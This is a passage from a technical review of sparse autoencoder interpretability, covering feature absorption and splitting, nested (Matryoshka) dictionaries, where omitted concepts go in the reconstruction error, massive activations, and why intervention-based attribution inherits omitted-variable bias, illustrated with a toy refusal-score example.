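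In one dictionary of about 16,000 units, unit 6510 detected words starting with "s" with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Unit 1085, which is active on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of unit 6510's cosine. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as a typical activation of unit 6510, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

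Two interventions showed that the model used this component. Setting unit 1085 to zero reduced the correct letter's score far more than removing any other unit did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from unit 1085, setting the unit to zero no longer had a significant effect.

An explanation of the model's answer for "short" would therefore attribute an effect of "starts with S" to a unit labelled "short". The dictionary has a unit for "starts with S", unit 6510, so nobody would count the concept as missing. But that unit is off on this input, so the concept might as well be missing. A researcher who switched off unit 6510 to test whether the model relies on first letters would see no change in the answer for "short".

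Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial activations built from four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, a dictionary of four units recovered all of them. When one concept (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's unit stopped activating on inputs with the child, and the child's unit combined both concepts' directions.

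They also measured how often absorption happens. They counted a case only if all the main units for a letter were inactive, the probe was right, and one other unit, partly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. This rate is probably too low, because it misses cases in which several units share the absorbed concept or the main unit is only weakly active. Even so, absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in dictionaries of about 65,000 units than in those of about 16,000, and more common at low L0.

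Absorption worsens as a dictionary gets wider because it requires a unit for the child concept. A narrow dictionary has no unit for "short", so its "starts with S" unit has to cover that word too. Mixing occurs when the child has no unit, so it worsens as the dictionary gets narrower. One dictionary can have both faults. If it has units for "dog" and "labrador" but none for "whippet", the "dog" unit may be inactive on labradors and unusually active on whippets. Absorption may not keep worsening with width, since Peng and colleagues saw a general unit return in their widest dictionaries, which also had a higher L0.

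### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed a training method that penalises general units becoming inactive on special cases. Their Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries (its first 2,048 units, its first 6,144 and so on), each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. If a "starts with S" unit among the first 2,048 were inactive on "short", a later unit could repair the full reconstruction but not the reconstruction from the first 2,048.

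The researchers compared nested and ordinary dictionaries of 65,536 units for Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Units needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance accounted for | 72% | 70% |

The same happened in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 units had a unit active on "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. In a dictionary of 1,000 units, the corresponding unit was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own units. A nested dictionary of 25,000 units had a general unit active on all these words and also had units for the individual names. Training the nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

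But the first level of a nested dictionary is itself a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries mix concepts. Chanin and colleagues therefore argued, in their paper on mixing, that nesting reduces absorption by increasing mixing, which the absorption rate does not measure. For a parent and child, the two faults push the parent unit's encoder in opposite directions. Mixing adds a positive amount of the child's direction, and absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving each level its own weight $\beta_m$ in the training loss:

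$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\big(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\big) .$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ units and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. A further term keeps units from going dead. Equal weights give an ordinary nested dictionary, while putting all the weight on the outermost level gives an ordinary dictionary without nesting.

On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect units. For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 units, and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inward. A constant of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, beat both the ordinary and the nested design on three measures: detecting known concepts from a few units, splitting, and removing one concept without disturbing others. On a fourth measure,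 which tests the removal of spurious correlations, heavier weights on the inner levels did better, and they could not fully explain why this result differed.

They also showed that one weight per level can't always balance both faults for every concept. The amount of mixing depends on how often the child accompanies its parent, so children with different frequencies probably need different weights. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful units recur across training runs, so nesting doesn't settle which units are the right ones either.

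### What an optimal unit must satisfy

Dorrell showed that splitting and absorption would occur even if the model had general concepts, so their occurrence does not show that it lacks them. This result applies to dictionaries trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, assuming that the encoder finds the best activations for each input.

Suppose a dictionary has a unit for "dog", with direction $w_p$ and activation $z_p$, and one for "labrador", with direction $w_c$ and activation $z_c$. Both directions have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$. For any small $\epsilon$, the reconstruction stays the same if the "dog" unit becomes slightly less active on labradors and the "labrador" direction turns slightly towards "dog":

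$$z_p w_p + z_c w_c = (z_p - \epsilon z_c)\,w_p + z_c\,(w_c + \epsilon w_p) .$$

The new "labrador" direction is longer by a factor of about $1 + \epsilon\cos\theta$. Scaling it back to length 1 raises that unit's activation by the same factor, so the sum of the two activations changes by

$$-\epsilon\,(1 - \cos\theta)\,z_c .$$

This is negative unless the two directions are identical. The change is always possible because every labrador is a dog, which means $z_p$ is above zero whenever $z_c$ is. Training can therefore keep lowering the penalty until the "dog" unit is off for labradors. If both concepts always have strength 1, the process ends in complete absorption.

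Dorrell's general condition covers any two units $d$ and $k$. Let $\bar{z}_k$ be the average activation of unit $k$, and suppose that unit $k$ is sometimes inactive. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta_{dk}$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

$$\frac{z_k - \bar{z}_k}{\bar{z}_k}$$

takes on inputs where unit $d$ is off. If "labrador" is never active without "dog", the only such value is −1, which requires a cosine of 1. If the "dog" unit is off for labradors, the range also includes a large positive value, and any angle is allowed. Splitting "dog" into one unit per breed has the same effect, since the units are then never active together. (The full condition applies to all the units at once and replaces the range with a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the observed values.) Correlated concepts can satisfy the condition as long as each sometimes occurs strongly without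 the other.

Splitting in a language model's dictionary is weak evidence that there is no single correct list of concepts, because the training penalty would cause splitting whether or not such a list existed. In the four-concept experiment on absorption, the true list was known, and the dictionary failed to recover it even though it had enough units.

Widening the dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. If two units are active on one input, a single unit pointing along the model's activation can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller total activation. Dorrell notes that, with enough units, one of the best possible dictionaries has a unit for every data point. Fewer units suffice if many activations lie on the same rays from the decoder bias, or so close to the bias that reconstructing them isn't worth the penalty on total activation. Under this penalty, wider dictionaries move towards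 a list of inputs, so a researcher can't assume that the widest dictionary comes closest to the model's own concepts.

Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 small dictionary trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The 3,700 sufficiently active units form about 14 million ordered pairs, none of which violated it. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. When Dorrell applied the dictionary to other layers of the model, violations increased with distance from the layer it was trained on.

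The violations tended to involve hierarchies that were absent from the training data. One unit that was active on French loan words in English text was also active on much of French Wikipedia, including wherever a unit for "as" or "like" was active. Another was active on stray spaces in prose and on indentation in code. In code, it was active whenever a third unit was. That third unit marked nested indentation in code but islands and beaches in ordinary web text, so using a label based on web text would make an explanation of the model's behaviour on code absurd.

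Passing the test is much less informative than failing it, because the condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. A single input can satisfy it for a pair of units. If unit $k$ is active at twice its average on one input while unit $d$ is off, and both are off on some other input, the condition allows every angle between them. A dictionary could therefore pass even if its units absorb nearly all of a parent's special cases. The failures on distant data show that the dictionary is no longer the best description of those activations. Both the best units and the credit they receive depend on the data, as pseudo-true values do in regression.

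### Concepts with more than one dimension

Concepts that take a continuous range of values give a stronger reason to doubt that a correct list of directions exists. For example, a model may represent the day of the year as a circle, which has no natural number of parts. A dictionary with 12 units for the circle would divide the year into something like months, and one with 52 would divide it into something like weeks, but neither division would be the correct one.

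The number of units needed to represent a concept grows quickly with the concept's dimension. Suppose only one unit is active at a time and the reconstruction may miss each point by at most a tenth of its length. Each unit then covers directions within about 5.7 degrees of its own. A circle needs 32 units, an ordinary sphere needs at least 400, and a sphere in four dimensions needs at least 4,700. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that this growth is exponential in general. The growth stops if the dictionary can combine as many directions at once as the concept has dimensions. But they also proved that a penalty on the sum of activations pushes training away from that solution and towards many narrow units.

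These units come at the expense of other concepts. Michaud and colleagues worked out the trade-off for the case where the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss from each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ units. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width $N$. If it is smaller, the number grows only as

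$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} ,$$

and the number of concepts found per unit falls towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find about 40 times as many concepts. Nobody knows either exponent for a real language model, and the problem may be milder for concepts that also vary in strength.

Dalili and Mahdavi instead give each concept a group of directions and limit the number of active groups. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space and trained dictionaries of width 256. Five standard designs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of nearly parallel units, while the new design covered each with a single group. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, the new design reduced splitting and absorption with roughly half the training data. If a group has at least as many directions as the concept has dimensions, the best solution is unique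 apart from the order of the groups and rotations within them. Curved concepts are therefore evidence against a list of single directions, but a model could still have a definite list of subspaces.

### What merging does to an attribution

When a dictionary is too small to separate two cases, one unit may cover both. Bussmann and Leask found that the 768-unit GPT-2 dictionary had a single unit for weekdays, which was close to the average of the separate units for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-unit dictionary. The credit a merged unit receives is also an average.

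Suppose a unit is active, always at strength 1, on requests that mention poison. In 10% of them the user wants to poison someone, which raises the model's refusal score by 2. In the other 90% the user wants first aid, which lowers the score by 0.2. All other requests have a score of zero. A regression of the score on the unit gives the frequency-weighted average of the two effects:

$$0.10 \times 2 + 0.90 \times (-0.2) = 0.02 .$$

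The researcher would conclude that poison hardly matters to refusal, although it matters a great deal in one case and somewhat in the other.

The gradient method gives the same number. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the directions for the two cases, the least-squares direction of the merged unit is $0.1\,a_1 + 0.9\,a_2$, so its estimated credit is 0.02 on every request that mentions poison. For a request from a would-be poisoner, the true contribution is 2, and the remaining 1.98 is in the reconstruction error.

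The average also changes with the data, even when the model stays the same. If half of the requests that mention poison came from poisoners, the unit's credit would be 0.9. If one in eleven did, the credit would be zero. If only 1% did, it would be −0.18, and the unit would seem to make refusal less likely.

If both cases had the same effect, merging them would not make the explanation less accurate. A dictionary with one unit for the letter "L" is therefore detailed enough to explain a behaviour that is the same for capital and lowercase letters, but too coarse for one that differs between them. Researchers can check this for a particular behaviour by dividing a unit's inputs into plausible cases and measuring the effect in each. They don't need to settle how many concepts the model has first, but the check covers only the divisions they think of.

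The explanation that weapons cause refusals is wrong however we divide the requests into concepts. Removing the weapon from a request without changing the user's purpose would not change the score, whether intent is one concept, a dozen or a region of a curved surface. The explanation therefore can't be defended by saying that every dictionary has its own boundaries and that "harmful intent" is just one way of dividing the requests.

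## Whether omitted concepts end up in the units or in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction and the reconstruction error add up to the activation, so a concept without its own unit must end up in one or both of them. If its effect on the model's behaviour ends up in the error, a researcher can at least see that something is unexplained, but if the effect ends up in a unit, it looks like that unit's own effect.

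In the refusal example, the decoder formula places harmful intent partly in the units and partly in the reconstruction error, and the gradient method gives the same numbers as the short regression. On every request that mentions a weapon, the weapons unit gets a credit of 1.05, the decoder bias gets 0.15, and the error gets the regression's residual. Those residuals average zero, so a researcher who averages attributions over these requests would see the weapons unit's credit but no sign of a missing concept.

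### What should happen when the dictionary grows

Suppose a wider dictionary gives harmful intent its own unit. If Chanin and colleagues are right, the weapons unit should turn 19 degrees towards the pure weapons direction. If Peng and colleagues are right, the units for common concepts should hardly move, and the new unit should capture a concept that was previously left in the reconstruction error. The error shrinks in both cases, so a smaller error doesn't favour either view.

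The proof of the recovery principle uses a dictionary that leaves out rare concepts completely, but only to bound the error. A trained dictionary may reach a lower error than this one by mixing concepts in its units, so the proof doesn't show that omitted concepts stay in the error.

The decoder formula shows how both views can be partly right. The table applies the formula to the refusal example and to the one-unit experiments of Chanin and colleagues, in which the included concept was present in 25% of inputs.

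| Relation of the omitted concept to the included one | Share in the unit's direction | Amount in the bias | Part of its variance left in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Child | 0.20 | 0 | 84% |
| Positively correlated | 0.10 | 0.10 | 98% |
| Negatively correlated | −0.10 | 0.20 | 99% |
| Harmful intent, with a weapons unit | 0.35 | 0.05 | 86% |

The share of an omitted concept that ends up in a unit is a regression slope, while the fraction of the concept's variance removed from the reconstruction error is a squared correlation, which is often much smaller. A unit can therefore contain a tenth of an omitted concept while 98% of that concept's variance stays in the error. These figures assume a fixed encoder.

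### Small shifts and loose matches

The two groups' main measurements capture different things. Chanin and colleagues' hedging degree measures how far older units move along the directions of newly added ones. Peng and colleagues count how many units have a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary.

Suppose a unit's direction is $a + s\,b$, where $b$ is an omitted concept perpendicular to $a$ and both have length 1. When $b$ gets its own unit, the old unit becomes purely $a$. The cosine between the old unit's directions before and after is

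$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} ,$$

and the old unit moves along $b$ by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} .$$

For a small share, the movement is about $s$, but the cosine falls by only about $s^2/2$.

| Share $s$ | Cosine before and after | Movement along the new unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The unit in every row passes the 0.7 threshold, even in the last row, where it contains as much of the omitted concept as of its own. Peng and colleagues tried other thresholds, up to 0.8, but even at 0.8 a unit can pass with 0.75 times as much of the omitted concept as of its own.

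The hedging degree would pick up all these movements, but it is hard to interpret for other reasons. It averages over all units, so a low value could mean that every unit moved a little or that a few moved a lot. It also ignores the sign of the movement, so a unit that gains some of the new direction raises the hedging degree as much as one that loses the same amount. A positive value therefore shows that units moved, but not that they became purer.

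The two groups' results are therefore compatible. About 70% of the units in a dictionary of 4,096 can have counterparts in every larger dictionary while most of them still contain parts of other concepts. For example, the Gemini unit for words that begin with "a" is easy to recognise but still contaminated. Its weight on the "a" direction from the widest dictionary was 0.91. Since the prefix directions in that dictionary are mostly close to perpendicular, its cosine with that direction should also be about 0.9, well above the threshold. The rest of the unit's direction then has a length of about 0.4, and the four two-letter prefixes that Peng and colleagues display account for only 0.14 of it.

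Even a small share of an omitted concept in a unit can matter for attribution, because the unit's credit depends on the concept's effect on the output as well as its share. If the omitted concept affects the output 20 times as strongly as the unit's own concept, a share of 0.05 doubles the unit's credit, although the cosine between the mixed and the pure unit would be 0.999.

### What the error contains

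Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly. They used 329 publicly available dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and asked how much of the error a linear function of the activation could predict. They fitted this function on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It splits the error into two parts,

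$$e = Lx + n ,$$

where the matrix $L$ gives the best linear prediction and $n$ is the nonlinear remainder.

If a missing concept's direction is roughly perpendicular to those of the included concepts, a linear map can extract it from the activation. Mistakes caused by the encoder's cut-offs are harder to predict with a linear map, because the encoder is not linear.

A linear function of the activation accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary. The predicted error did more than correct for reconstructions that were too short, since its cosine with the activation was only about 0.5. The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, as a linear function usually accounted for 70 to 95% of its variance, although it did worse in the first and last few layers.

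As dictionary width increased at a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed at about the same fraction of the activation's variance in one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, that fraction fell somewhat. Larger dictionaries also had the largest reconstruction errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

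To explain these results, Engels and colleagues divided the error into three sources. Leaving aside the bias, and writing $I$ for the included concepts and $O$ for the omitted ones, the error is

$$e = D(x) + \sum_{i \in I}\big(z_i a_i - f_i(x)\,w_i\big) + \sum_{j \in O} z_j a_j .$$

The term $D(x)$ is a dense part of the activation that no short list of directions can describe. The first sum is the error the dictionary introduces by representing included concepts incorrectly, and the second contains the omitted concepts. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part of the error consists mostly of omitted concepts and $D(x)$, while the nonlinear part consists mostly of introduced error. The linear part would then shrink as the dictionary gets wider, because concepts that were omitted get units.

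This explanation fits the view that small dictionaries leave rare concepts in the error, but mixing would produce a similar pattern. In the decoder formula, the error is a weighted sum of the strengths of the omitted and included concepts. If those strengths are linear functions of the activation, a linear map can predict the whole error, whatever the allocation coefficients are. In the equation above, mixing is part of the introduced error, and the intent in the weapons unit partly cancels the intent in the last sum. So the size of the linear part doesn't show how much of a missing concept is in the units.

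Engels and colleagues checked their method on activations for which they controlled the sources of error. They used a dictionary's reconstructions as the activations, removed some units to imitate omitted concepts, and added random noise to imitate the other two sources. Their estimates closely followed the amounts of noise, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. But they did not retrain the dictionary after removing the units, so the check assumed that the remaining units would not absorb parts of the missing concepts. The method also failed on sums of random directions, even without noise.

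Engels and colleagues also compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error more directly. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 units whose error split about equally between the two, and trained a new dictionary on each part. The new dictionaries left 54% of the variance in the linear part unexplained and 59% in the nonlinear part. Labels for units from the linear part were about five percentage points better at predicting when the unit would be active. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small if the linear part consists mostly of concepts that a larger dictionary would have units for and the nonlinear part doesn't.

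The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the part's size. Choosing better unit activations while keeping the unit directions fixed lowered the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the trend in the middle layers continues, wider dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear part.

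### Which concepts can stay in the error

Dorrell approached the question from theory and derived a condition that anything left in the error must satisfy if the dictionary is optimal. Consider a missing concept with strength $s$, mean strength $\bar{s}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between its direction and that of some unit. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

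$$\lambda\,\frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma^2}$$

takes on inputs where the unit is off. Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on total activation.

The condition comes from checking whether a small change to the unit's activation would lower the loss. Adding a little of the missing concept's pattern to the activation can improve the reconstruction. But an activation can't be negative, so if the pattern is below zero on any input where the unit is off, the whole pattern has to shift upwards, which raises the penalty. The missing concept can stay in the error if this extra penalty is at least as large as the improvement in reconstruction, so a heavier penalty allows more to stay there.

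For a concept that is either absent or present with strength 1, the condition depends on the fraction $p$ of inputs that contain it. If the concept sometimes occurs while the unit is off, its cosine with the unit can be anywhere from $-\lambda/p$ to $\lambda/(1-p)$. This range includes zero, so a concept perpendicular to the unit can stay in the error. If the concept never occurs while the unit is off, the cosine must be exactly $\lambda/(1-p)$.

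"Labrador" never occurs without "dog", so an optimal dictionary with a "dog" unit must put some of a perpendicular "labrador" direction into that unit rather than leave it all in the error. Dorrell also considers an intermediate case, in which "yellow" is strong in daytime scenes and weak elsewhere. The "yellow" direction can then stay in the error unless it points away from the "daytime" unit's direction.

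On this account, each view is right about some of the missing concepts. Those that vary freely while the units are off can remain in the error, while children of included concepts have to enter their parents' units. But a concept that satisfies the condition may still be partly in a unit, because the condition applies to what remains in the error after the decoder has fitted the activations as well as it can.

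When Dorrell applied dictionaries trained on web text to other datasets, the clearest violations of the residual condition again came from units active on whitespace in code. For these inputs, the error contained structure that a dictionary trained on code could have captured.

Engels and colleagues studied dictionaries that limit the number of active units rather than total activation, so Dorrell's condition may not hold in the same form for these dictionaries.

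### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

A dictionary that accounts for 99% of the variance may still be missing concepts, because mixing them into the units it has improves this score. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss of a single unit in two parent-and-child cases. When the child is present in a quarter of the parent's occurrences, replacing the pure parent direction with the best mixture lowers the average squared error from 0.10 to 0.07. When the child is present in three quarters, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

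A few unusually large entries in the activation can also dominate the score. Many language models have these "massive activations", often at the first token of a text. They can make the activations vary far more along one direction than along all the others combined. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten models and found that this direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

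The fraction of variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained is a weighted average. If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and $U_1$ and $U_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained fractions along that direction and outside it,

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}} .$$

The dictionaries reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible, and

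$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w} .$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If a concept such as harmful intent lies mostly outside that direction, omitting it would barely change the total variance explained.

The problem is much milder in some other models and dictionaries. The factor was about 2.1 for the open Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction's share fell from 97% to 3% when Delisle and Tan excluded the first token. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, so their Llama results should be less affected.

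Massive activations also made the units with the largest effects less reproducible. A dictionary can reconstruct the dominant direction with one aligned unit or with several partly aligned units whose other components cancel. Training that limits only the number of active units does not favour the single unit, and different random seeds gave different sets of units. In five of the models, 47 to 63% of all units had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in a dictionary trained with another seed. Among the 50 units whose removal harmed the model's predictions most, only 5 to 11% had such a match. The match rate for a whole dictionary can therefore overstate how reproducible the units named in an explanation are.

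Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the 50 most important units then had matches. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Their dictionaries had only four units per dimension, so wider ones might leave less unexplained.

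### An experiment that would settle it

To find out where omitted concepts go, researchers need data in which they know every concept, and they need to train dictionaries of several widths on it. The simplest version would have fewer concepts than dimensions, for example 2,000 concepts with perpendicular directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Dictionaries of 250, 500 and 1,000 units would still be undercomplete. For each omitted concept $j$, with a direction of length 1,

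$$z_j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,(w_i \cdot a_j) \;+\; b_{\text{dec}} \cdot a_j \;+\; e \cdot a_j .$$

The three terms measure how much of the concept is in the units, in the bias and in the error. If omitted concepts usually mix into the units, many of the dot products $w_i \cdot a_j$ should be clearly different from zero, and they should shrink when concept $j$ gets its own unit. If small dictionaries drop rare concepts instead, the dot products should be close to zero for the units of common concepts, and nearly all of the dropped concept's variation should be in the error term.

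The concepts would need realistic frequencies, correlations and hierarchies, because the two views make similar predictions when concepts are independent. The L0 would have to suit each width, since having too few active units also causes mixing. The researchers could also add units to a partly trained dictionary, as Chanin and colleagues did, so they could follow each old unit without matching it to a new one. A later version could add a dominant direction like the one that massive activations produce.

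Peng and colleagues ran simulations close to this design, with up to 4,096 known concepts and six widths. But they fixed the decoder bias at zero, so the average strength of an omitted concept had to go into the units or the error. They also reported only whether the dictionary recovered each concept. Their criterion for directions was a cosine of at least 0.9, which a unit can meet while containing a share of up to 0.48 of another concept. The code is public, so another group could let the bias vary and record the dot products. With 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04, so this version could reveal large shares in individual units but not very small ones.

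## Whether measuring effects by intervention removes the bias

Randomized experiments are the standard remedy for omitted-variable bias. If a doctor assigns a drug by coin toss, the patients who get it are on average as healthy as those who don't. This makes the expected allocation coefficient in the omitted-variable formula zero, so the bias disappears however strongly health affects the outcome.

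Interpretability researchers can set a unit to zero on a given request and keep the rest of the activation the same. If the output changes, removing the unit must have caused the change. This is the main argument for preferring intervention attribution to observational attribution, and it is valid for the unit. But setting a unit to zero removes everything its direction contains, including any part of an omitted concept that training has mixed into that direction.

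### Removing the weapons unit

In the refusal example, the score is 3 times harmful intent plus 0 times weapons. Suppose the model computes it as a linear function of the activation, so that one unit of the pure intent direction adds 3 and one unit of the pure weapon direction adds nothing. Subtracting the pure weapon direction would then leave every score unchanged, correctly showing that the weapons concept has no effect on the score.

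The dictionary doesn't contain that direction. By the decoder formula, its weapons unit points along $a_{\text{weapon}} + 0.35\,a_{\text{intent}}$, so removing the unit lowers the score by $0.35 \times 3 = 1.05$.

| Request | Original score | Without the pure weapon direction | Without the weapons unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, harmful intent | 3 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Weapon, no harmful intent | 0 | 0 | −1.05 |

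The experiment gives the same wrong number as the regression, and it does so on every request that mentions a weapon, so the effect looks perfectly consistent. On the harmless requests, the experiment leaves the activation with an intent strength of −0.35, which no real request produces.

A real model might ignore such a negative amount. If the score couldn't fall below zero, removing the unit would lower it by 1.05 on the 40 harmful requests and leave it unchanged on the 60 harmless ones. The average effect would be 0.42, still well above the true value of zero. Training the encoder together with the decoder can increase the error. With the 0.82 share of intent calculated earlier, removing enough of the unit to take out the whole weapon component would lower the unclipped score by 2.46.

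### Why the two methods agree

The agreement between the experiment and the regression is general. The derivation below is new, but it needs only the least-squares formula.

Let the output be a linear function of the activation, $y = c + g \cdot x$, and let $f$ be the list of unit activations. A decoder that minimises the average squared error has the directions

$$W = \mathrm{Cov}(x, f)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)^{-1} .$$

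Now regress the output on all the unit activations together, without changing anything in the model. The coefficients are

$$b = \mathrm{Var}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, y) = \mathrm{Var}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, x)\,g = W^\top g .$$

For unit $i$ this means $b_i = g \cdot w_i$. The gradient attribution is therefore

$$A_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot w_i) = f_i(x)\,b_i ,$$

which is also exactly how much the output falls when a researcher sets the unit to zero. Per unit of activation, the measured effect equals the coefficient of the short regression. If each unit's activation equals the strength of its concept, both are

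$$g \cdot a_i + \sum_{j \,\in\, O} G_{ij}\,(g \cdot a_j) ,$$

the concept's own effect plus the same omitted-variable bias as before.

Measuring effects by intervention does not remove the bias, because the dictionary is learned from observational data. Training fits the decoder to concepts as they happen to occur together, and the researcher then intervenes along the resulting directions.

The result requires a linear output, a least-squares decoder and a regression that uses all the units and the dictionary's own training data. It holds even if the encoder is poor or the model doesn't represent concepts as directions. With a sparsity penalty the equality is only approximate, and the two numbers can differ widely if the response is curved. The experiment still correctly measures the effect of the unit as built, and the error comes from treating that measurement as the effect of the concept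 in the unit's label.

### What the experiment does correct

Researchers usually score one unit at a time, by its correlation with the behaviour or by the difference in its average activation between two groups of inputs. They rarely regress the behaviour on all units together. Any other concept can therefore bias a unit's score, even if that concept has its own unit.

Suppose a wider dictionary has separate, pure units for weapons and intent. A regression of the score on the weapons unit alone still gives 1.05, but removing that unit now correctly changes nothing. Intervention therefore corrects the bias from concepts that have units, but not from concepts that lack them. A regression on both units would work equally well here. With tens of thousands of units and only a few hundred prompts, however, a regression on all the units has no unique solution, so intervention is a real improvement.

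The experiment also depends on different data from the regression. The regression reflects how often weapons and intent occur together in the text under study, while the experiment uses the unit's direction, which reflects how often they occurred together in the dictionary's training text. Adding the earlier history questions as a second body of text gives four combinations of training text and text under study, and the true effect of weapons is zero in each.

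| Dictionary's training text | Text under study | Regression on weapon mentions | Removing the weapons unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | Original requests | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Original requests | History questions | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| History questions | Original requests | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| History questions | History questions | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the experiment is much more biased than the regression. In the third, the experiment nearly eliminates the bias because weapons and intent appeared separately in the dictionary's training text.

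In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that experiments on units separated gender from profession, which coincided perfectly in the task's own data. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so no regression on these biographies could have separated the two properties. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, the classifier's answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time.

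The researchers found the 67 units with the largest estimated effects on the classifier. They read passages that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Further training on the original biased biographies brought profession accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

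The dictionaries were trained separately on the underlying model, Pythia-70M, presumably on text in which gender and profession vary more freely. The units were evidently pure enough for this purpose. Some profession information may still have been mixed into the 55 units, which would help explain why further training recovered several points of accuracy, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How far probes and interventions differ in language models

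Researchers often find units by observation and then intervene on them, for example by removing a unit or steering (adding some of its direction to the activation). Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether the observational evidence determines the effect of the intervention.

They proved that in general it does not. Suppose a researcher has recorded only two prompts, with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and plans to steer along a direction $v$ perpendicular to $x_1 - x_2$. Take the model's output function $F$ and form another:

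$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v \cdot (x - x_1) .$$

For any number $t$, both functions give the same outputs on the two recorded prompts, but their slopes along $v$ differ by $t$. The recorded outputs are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The same holds for more prompts whenever the average edit has a component outside the space spanned by the differences between recorded activations.

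Small samples easily meet this condition. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group contained at most eleven prompts, so the differences within it spanned at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and over 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside those dimensions. The argument would not apply if the data were varied enough to cover every direction. It also covers only what can be learned from recorded activations and outputs, since anyone with access to the model can compute the gradient.

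Their next result explains why the two methods disagree once the gradient is known. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the change that an intervention makes to the activation. Its attribution is the average first-order effect,

$$\alpha = \mathrm{E}\big[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\big] .$$

The observational prediction, $\rho$, comes from a linear probe, in this case a regression of the output on how far the activation points along the unit's direction. Multiplying the slope by the average change in that quantity gives $\rho$. With the letters changed slightly, the exact difference is

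$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - v .$$

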